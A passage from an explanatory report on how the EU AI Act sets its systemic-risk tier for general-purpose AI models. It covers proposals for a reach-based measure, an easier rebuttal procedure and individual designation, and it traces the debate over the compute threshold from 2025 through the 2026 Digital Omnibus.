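Another study from the same collection, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes using reach, the number of people who use a model, as an indicator of systemic risk. A mediocre model can do a lot of harm if hundreds of millions of people rely on it. Nobody knows a new model's reach before its release, so the duties would usually begin afterwards and could delay an upgrade, but not the first version.

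Requiring every model in the tier to have wide reach would work badly. Claude Mythos Preview initially went to only about 50 organisations, so the stricter duties would not have applied to it despite its exceptional hacking ability.

### Easier rebuttal and individual designation

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter, support revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows developers to contest the presumption, so the experts presumably want something easier to use. The current procedure is awkward because a developer must notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer could compare the planned model with existing ones instead.

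The Commission could, for example, publish a benchmark score below which it would normally accept that a model poses no systemic risk. Models such as Mistral Large, which is just above the threshold and now far behind the frontier, could then leave the tier, while the most capable models would remain in it. The duties continue while the Commission considers a challenge, so an easier procedure would bring a release forward only if the Commission decided before the planned launch.

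Individual designation suits unusual models that a general rule misses, but it gives developers less certainty because they can't work out a model's status from its training compute. The Commission's staff would have to study each model and defend the decision, so they could hardly do this for every capable model. If the Commission acts only after the release, the designation itself can't delay the first version, though a developer that expects to be designated might wait.

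### The politics of the threshold since 2025

In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. France had an interest because LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), citing Epoch AI, listed Large 2, from the French company Mistral, among the models above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

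On 14 October the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts, including the one by Erben and colleagues. The experts had worked closely with the AI Office, but the recommendation of 10^26 is theirs, not the Commission's.

The Commission's plans for 2026 were less clear. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document gave low priority to new criteria for designating models with systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same document, listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority. A review need not lead to a change, and in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged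 it to act.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, left Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act unchanged, including the threshold in Article 51 and the developers' duties in Articles 53 and 55. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

The Omnibus did give the AI Office more work. The office now has sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to look into such a system, the office has four months to say whether it will act. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. If the office doesn't get them, the case for a shorter list of models will be stronger.

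The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, doesn't include a new threshold in its timeline, and there is no public sign that the Commission has adopted one since. The Commission can do so until August 2029, and this power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission adopted a higher threshold in January 2027, it could take effect in April, or in July if the Parliament or the Council extended its review by three months. Both dates are before the August 2027 deadline for older models.
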